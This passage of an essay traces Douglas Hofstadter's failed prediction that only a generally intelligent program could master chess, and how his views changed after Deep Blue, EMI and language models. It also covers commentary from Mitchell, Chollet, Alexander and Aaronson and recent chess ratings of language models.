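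Hofstadter made his plainest admission in May 2014, when he told about 20 engineers at Google that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. Mitchell was there and describes the meeting in her 2019 book. The rapid improvement of chess programs in the 1980s and 1990s had first made him doubt his sense of how far off AI was. He stood by his other speculations from 1979, but he told the engineers that he was terrified, and much of what he described was his experience with EMI. He explained to Mitchell afterwards that if a small chip could trivialise a mind like Chopin's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

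This is hard to reconcile with the "so what?" of a year earlier, unless the two remarks were about different questions. He could think that Deep Blue explained nothing about Kasparov and still be frightened by how little machinery it had taken to beat him.

### Language models

Hofstadter's views changed much more once he had seen language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can converse and work on many kinds of task. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Kim, he said computers had started doing things they "shouldn't be able to do". He named the defeat of Kasparov first, then Go, translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he wavered between five years and twenty, and he found it traumatic to watch his core beliefs collapse.

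In 1996 Hofstadter said that Deep Blue's win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. In 2023 he placed its later victory at the start of a series of advances that might end with machines far more intelligent than people. He did not say that Deep Blue had been intelligent after all, but it became harder for him to treat chess as a special case once computers could do so many other tasks too.

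He also gave Kim an argument for taking the new systems seriously, based on the idea in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world systematically and consistently. The words in a random-sentence program he wrote in the 1960s tracked nothing, so they had no meaning. He thought ChatGPT's words often did track things, although it still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (when *n* = 1, the number is 4). He argued that if the words have meaning, the system has ideas; if it has ideas, it is thinking; and if it is thinking, it has some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it the current systems were.

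Each step of that argument is open to question, particularly the last, but the argument shows how much his views had changed. He also said that the human mind was perhaps not as "impenetrably complex" as he had believed when he wrote the book, which is close to the third of his causes for pessimism.

Two years later, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him. Hofstadter said it did, and so did the rest of today's AI. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. He thought it "very possible" that an explosion of machine intelligence was coming. Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and in 2025 he was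 wondering about 2033. The first change seems to fall in the years of EMI and Deep Blue, but he didn't tell Horgan what had prompted it, and neither of them mentioned chess.

### Did he move the goalposts?

An unflattering reading of this history is that Hofstadter said chess required intelligence, and after a machine mastered it, he decided that it never had. Plenty of people responded to Deep Blue in this way. Days after the 1997 match, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted how many were "rushing to assure us" that the machine wasn't really intelligent. McDermott, a computer scientist, had himself told students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett mocks the excuse that chess doesn't count for much compared with art now that a computer is champion. Neither remark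 names Hofstadter, but he did say something similar to the New York Times.

On the other reading, Hofstadter acknowledged that he was wrong to believe only an intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, but kept his separate belief that intelligence requires the ability to jump out of the system.

The second reading is closer to the truth. Hofstadter didn't move the goalposts, because Deep Blue, which could only play chess, failed the standard for intelligence he had published in 1979. He changed his opinion of chess in response to evidence, and he acknowledged the change openly, using the phrases "I used to think" and "dead wrong."

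Shannon had foreseen a choice between accepting that machines could think and narrowing the concept of thinking. This choice did not trouble Hofstadter. He had always believed that machines could think, so he could conclude that chess was a poor test of whether they did.

But the second reading is too generous to him in one respect, because it leaves out his trust in his own sense of which activities are deep enough to need a mind. That sense had misled him about chess, yet in 1996 he still relied on it for music and literature. His reason, that they need a soul, was also harder to test than a claim about winning at chess. If he had stopped there, it would be difficult to answer the suspicion that he was moving the goalposts, since he could have stopped calling each art deep once machines learned to imitate it.

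EMI made Hofstadter ask whether music was shallower than he had thought, but he also asked whether the human mind was. He refused to dismiss the program as trivial, which he said would have been "cowardly and dishonest". By 2023 programs were writing poetry. Rather than deny that poetry requires thought, he said that he had to start crediting their words with meaning, and that where there was meaning there was thinking.

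## What Mitchell and others conclude from the failure

In Melanie Mitchell's account, Hofstadter's guess was reasonable given the evidence of the 1970s, but he had overestimated what chess requires. Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy-making under him, discusses the prediction in "Terrified", the prologue to *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, under the heading "Chess and the First Seed of Doubt". The prologue describes the 2014 meeting at which Hofstadter told Google's engineers he had been wrong about chess.

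The engineers seemed mystified by Hofstadter's fear, and Mitchell left the meeting confused too. She concluded that he was afraid intelligence, creativity, emotions and perhaps even consciousness would be too easy to produce, so that what he valued most in people would turn out to be a "bag of tricks". He wasn't worried, in her view, about AI becoming too smart or too malicious. Chess alone gives his fear only modest support, since Deep Blue's win isn't evidence that Kasparov's method was simple.

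At the time, Mitchell thought AI had advanced in some narrow areas but would not reach general human-level intelligence within a century, let alone in the 30 years that several of the engineers predicted. She believed the optimists vastly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence. After the meeting, she wondered whether she had underestimated AI.

Mitchell has also explained why she was never persuaded by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts of superhuman AI troubled Hofstadter. Kurzweil argued from exponential progress in hardware, but she saw no such progress in software or in our understanding of intelligence. Chess is an awkward case for this reply because faster hardware closed most of the gap between programs and the best human players. It would be a good reply if general intelligence, unlike chess, needs ideas nobody has had yet.

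### Mitchell's position in 2026

In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that coping with novelty takes "world models", internal models of how things work, and that analogy is very much part of this. She didn't think language models had that capacity yet. Hearst had similarly claimed that nobody could reach the top in chess without a general grasp of abstract concepts. Mitchell's claim is about unfamiliar situations, where a program can't rely on having searched or practised the same task millions of times.

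She also told Riley that people often aren't that general either, and that she thinks their generality comes more from living among other people than from their individual minds. If she's right, human general intelligence is a less definite standard than the 1979 prediction assumed.

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces a conversation in which Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she describes a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a chess win that a machine has general intelligence, because a different process can produce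 the same performance.

Mitchell's doubts about novelty are harder to defend now than in 2019. The Quanta conversation also covers recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, and new mathematics is a demanding test of whether a system can deal with the unfamiliar. Her estimate of more than a century now looks much too long. Hofstadter made a similar mistake about chess when he assumed that machines would not soon overcome a limit of the programs he knew.

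### Abstraction and chess skill

Davis thought Hofstadter was wrong about chess but "profoundly right" about the ability to step outside a game and reason about it from a higher level. He credited that ability with Kasparov's 1996 victory over Deep Blue, in which Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and exploited them.

This evidence looked much weaker a year later, after Kasparov had tried the same approach and lost. Davis had already written that even if some later program overcame a human's ability to abstract within a chess match, a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative and adaptive powers than one who can't. His claim is plausible, but no chess result could count against it, so it needs support from tasks where adapting matters more than in chess.

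In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explains why chess misled people. He quotes a 1973 paper in which Allen Newell, another founder of AI, lists what chess involves: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. People assumed that a program would need all of these to master the game. Chollet replies that humans do use them to play chess, though a program can take shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thought. He argues that general abilities make it possible to master chess, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

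The mistake is natural because people have to learn chess, and the ability they use to learn it could have taught them many other things. Chollet says we can therefore safely assume that a strong human player is intelligent. That may be too generous, since many brilliant players are unexceptional at everything else, but a strong player has at least shown an ability to learn. We can't infer the same about a machine whose builders supplied the skill.

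Chollet describes two ways to produce skill without general ability. Engineers can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it needed. By that standard, we can learn almost nothing about a system's intelligence from its chess rating alone.

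Chollet also answers the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. He says the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. The programmers used intelligence to write the chess program, and the program is the product. This is the best of the explanations for why Hofstadter's prediction failed, because it identifies the faulty inference and explains why that inference works for people. It doesn't establish that general ability will produce chess mastery in a machine, which nobody could test until recently.

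### A run of surprises

In January 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cited the prediction to support the idea that AI tools could keep getting more powerful without ever becoming generally intelligent agents. He made the broader point that June in "Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling", writing that people had been surprised "again and again" by how much AI could do without general intelligence. One of his examples was the chess computer Deep Blue, which couldn't play checkers.

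Alexander added that by 2022 there were systems that could switch between poetry and chess, but even this seemed to him "a clever parlor trick" rather than real intelligence. He thought almost nobody had predicted that, and said he had no idea where such systems would end up.

The pattern is real, and it is a useful warning to anyone who says that some task will require general intelligence. It is weaker support for the January idea, because successes by narrow programs can show that particular tasks don't need generality, but not that powerful systems will never have it. The poetry-and-chess systems that Alexander himself uses as an example are already hard to call narrow.

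He returned to chess in a 2024 post, which the archive quotes on its page *Deep Blue*. He wrote that scientists of the 1970s had sometimes suggested a machine would be truly intelligent if it beat people at chess, and that when one did, it "obviously wasn't intelligent". He grouped this with other achievements that people had come to find boring, including GPT-4's poetry. This challenges Chollet's answer somewhat. It is reasonable to drop a test after finding that a machine can pass it by a shortcut, but someone who drops every test after a machine passes it should say what evidence would change their mind.

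### Intelligence without built-in self-reference

Davis defended Hofstadter's emphasis on stepping outside a system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the success of language models has undermined a closely related idea. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he recalls that he and many other young readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* learned from it that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference and "strange loops". A strange loop is Hofstadter's term for a system whose levels lead back to where they started, as when a sentence refers to itself.

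Aaronson writes that by September 2026, AI outperformed most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that its builders never needed to add anything about self-reference. (He sets aside the instructions that tell a model its name and role, which it doesn't need in order to behave intelligently.) The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, and they learned to do so from the same training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares them to ordinary computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input, although nobody added this as a special feature.

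Aaronson notes that a defender of Hofstadter could argue that strange loops might emerge in a language model without anyone building them, and he agrees that nothing in the book required engineers to build them. But he doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find the idea a useful way to think about these systems.

This bears on Hofstadter's fourth claim, that real intelligence requires the ability to jump out of the system. The claim is about what an intelligent program can do, so a program that picked up the ability as a by-product of training would meet that requirement. Hofstadter called the ability "programmed", which suggests he expected someone to write it, though he may have meant only that a program would have it. Aaronson makes a strong case against using self-reference as a recipe for building AI, but it does not refute the fourth claim.

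It is harder to tell whether the models really have the ability. Alexis Hunt, a reader who replied to the post, interpreted the relevant self-reference as reasoning about one's own thinking. She pointed out that a model can easily make up an account of why it did something, and asked how people can be confident that they don't do the same. A system's fluent talk about stepping back from a task is therefore only weak evidence that it can do so.

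### How well language models play chess

Language models discuss both chess and poetry, so they are the first systems that resemble the program Hofstadter imagined. Researchers can now study whether a system with broad ability also masters chess as a result.

Until recently, language models played chess very poorly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes tests in which the best models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, won at least 90 percent of their decided games against an opponent that moved at random. For a harder test, the researchers used a weak chess program, mostly set to ratings between 250 and 750, roughly beginner level. Some models had trouble even writing a move in valid notation. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4 percent of the answers from a version of Claude Opus were invalid in this way, compared with 0.07 percent for GPT-5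 with moderate reasoning.

The best models have since become much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated several models' ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess by having each play 32 games against chess programs of varying strength. They estimated 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The median grandmaster's rating on that scale is 2730. Taken literally, these ratings imply that Gemini would score between 4 and 5 percent of the points against such a player.

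Newer models appear on a public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. Some of its entries are:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | Feb 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
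| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Program that moves at random | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82–95 | 204 |

Lichess ratings are higher than those of the international chess federation, so the leaderboard converts Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243 to about 2132. That is the level of a strong club player, 750 points below Carlsen's record and somewhat better than the best chess programs when Hofstadter was writing. The leaderboard doesn't list which tools the models could use, but a model that consulted a chess engine would have a far higher rating.

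The figures are rough. Bhaskar and colleagues rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, but its leaderboard rating is only 1587. Different kinds of Lichess rating and different test conditions may explain some of the gap. On either measure, general ability has made the best language models competent at chess, but they are still well short of an ordinary grandmaster.

Chess strength also doesn't follow general ability closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, has a rating more than 1,200 points above GPT-5.5, which came out two and a half years later and is far more capable at almost everything else. The most likely explanation is that the older model's training included more chess, which fits Chollet's point that skill can come from practice. A good rating alone therefore can't show that a model worked out how to play from its general understanding.

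Bhaskar and colleagues also built a system called QUEEN that plays at 2697, close to the median grandmaster, and explains its moves in English. They joined a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, which already played at a nearly superhuman level without search. They first trained the connection on the sort of elementary question that Deep Blue couldn't answer, such as which pieces could give check. Then, in each of seven rounds, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model merged the explanations into one, and QUEEN trained on the result. The seven rounds raised its rating by 915 points.

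Most of QUEEN's chess strength seems to come from the Leela network. When the researchers replaced the network in an early version with a written list of piece positions, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, the same as a model that had lost all 32 of its games. The version without Leela might have improved in later rounds, but they didn't take it through them. QUEEN was also worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at describing the ideas behind its moves, even though it played much better. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge gave QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, against 3.30 for Gemini.

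Language models may still reach mastery without such help. OpenAI's leaderboard rating rose from 378 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 1996 with GPT-6 Astra in September. If a later model beats every human by its own reasoning, it will show that general ability is one way to master chess, as Chollet said it could be. Hofstadter's prediction will still be wrong, because Deep Blue and its successors mastered chess without general ability.

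A language model with access to a computer could beat everyone more easily by downloading Stockfish and playing its moves. Deciding to do that would be a modest case of jumping out of the system, but a narrow program would be choosing the moves.
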